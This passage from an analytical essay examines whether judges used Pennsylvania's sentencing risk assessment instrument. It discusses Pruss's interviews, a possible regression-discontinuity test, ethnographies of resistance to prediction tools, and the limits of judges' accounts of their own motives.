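This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. However, as in Virginia and Dane County, the total could have stayed the same because opposite changes cancelled out. Judges may have ordered more reports for defendants with the notation and fewer for everyone else.

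The interviews make this unlikely, since judges who don't look at the notation can't change their requests in response to it. The pandemic is harder to rule out as a complication because it was disrupting the courts when the instrument took effect. If it also led judges to order fewer reports, it could have hidden a small increase due to the notation.

Researchers could use records Pennsylvania already keeps to test more clearly whether the notation influenced judges. Using regression discontinuity, they could compare defendants who score 4 with those who score 5, and defendants who score 11 with those who score 12. The notation disappears at the first cutoff and returns at the second, and the judge sees no score on either side. An abrupt change in the number of reports at both cutoffs would therefore be good evidence that the notation influenced judges. In Kentucky and Virginia, a change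 in the risk label or classification made the same comparison harder to interpret.

The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to publish information on sentencing patterns and racial impact after the first year and to revalidate the instrument every three years. The commission's *Reports and Publications* lists a revalidation, but this doesn't show that judges used the instrument, since its scores could predict reoffending well even if no judge looked at them.

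The design does not seem to have changed since Pruss's study. In November 2024 the state's rules still prescribed the same notation and hid the risk category. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's bill *HB1799* (2019) would have repealed the requirement to have a risk assessment instrument, but it was still law in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

Pruss concludes that such instruments should be abolished because they use scarce resources and have not shown benefits in practice. Pennsylvania's experience supports that conclusion about its own tool, which took almost ten years to produce. It is weaker evidence against instruments that do give judges a score or recommendation. Kentucky's recommendation substantially increased release without money bail, though it had little effect on the number of people in jail.

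### Resistance that people may hide

Pennsylvania judges ignored the tool fairly openly, but sociologists have found more deliberate resistance elsewhere. Pruss describes two ethnographies, which are studies that observe people in their normal surroundings. Angèle Christin studied prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial risk assessment instrument, and Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who used PredPol, a crime prediction program.

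Both groups feared that the technology would limit their discretion and let managers monitor their work. They resisted by stalling and by manipulating data to make the system useless. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin concluded that resistance was strongest where managers also used the algorithm to supervise staff.

Pruss found some fear of this kind, especially in Philadelphia, where some judges resented any attempt to limit their discretion. But most judges accepted sentencing guidelines, which limit discretion much more than a suggestion to order a report does. And nobody was using the instrument to rate judges' performance.

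That could change, because each form sent to the commission records whether the judge received and considered the additional information. If the commission published those records by judge, some judges might order reports just to improve their numbers, and compliance would rise even if no report changed a sentence.

Brayne and Christin also argue that prediction tools can move discretion to less visible parts of an organization. Pruss found some support for this in counties where presentence reports already include a detailed risk assessment. Judges told her that probation officers have a lot of freedom in preparing these reports, and in one county the officer recommends a specific sentence. A study of judges' overrides there could miss decisions that the officer had already shaped.

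### How far to trust judges' accounts

Pruss's interviews suggest that judges don't always recognize their own motives. Nine judges said, without being asked, that judges don't like to be told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'.

A judge's claim to have ignored a risk assessment is easier to believe if the judge never saw it. The judge in *Loomis* read the COMPAS score and said it made no difference, but he could have been wrong, since a number can affect people without their noticing. A Pennsylvania judge who never looked for the notation can hardly have been directly affected by it. Judges who saw it and dismissed it are closer to the *Loomis* judge's position, although they had no number to anchor on.

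Interviews are still the best way to learn judges' different reasons for the same decision. Three judges might each decline to order a report, one because waiting for it would keep the defendant in jail, another because the county's reports are poor, and a third because nobody had told them about the notation. Court records would show three identical overrides, but the state would need faster reports for the first judge, better reports for the second, and training for the third.

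Watching judges at work can reveal behavior they don't mention in interviews, such as foot-dragging, and show when they cite scores in court. But a judge who cites a score may have relied on it or may be using it to defend a decision already made, and an observer may not be able to tell which from the judge's words.

In the Dane County trial, commissioners usually mentioned the PSA when they announced bail, but they would probably have made most of the decisions that matched its recommendation even without seeing it. Someone who read only the transcripts would have greatly overestimated the PSA's influence.

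Having a justification can also change what a judge decides. Albright theorizes that Kentucky judges released more people because the recommendation protected them from blame.

Pennsylvania's notation does not protect judges in this way. If a judge chooses probation and the person commits another crime, the judge cannot point to a low-risk rating on the form, because the commission removed those ratings.
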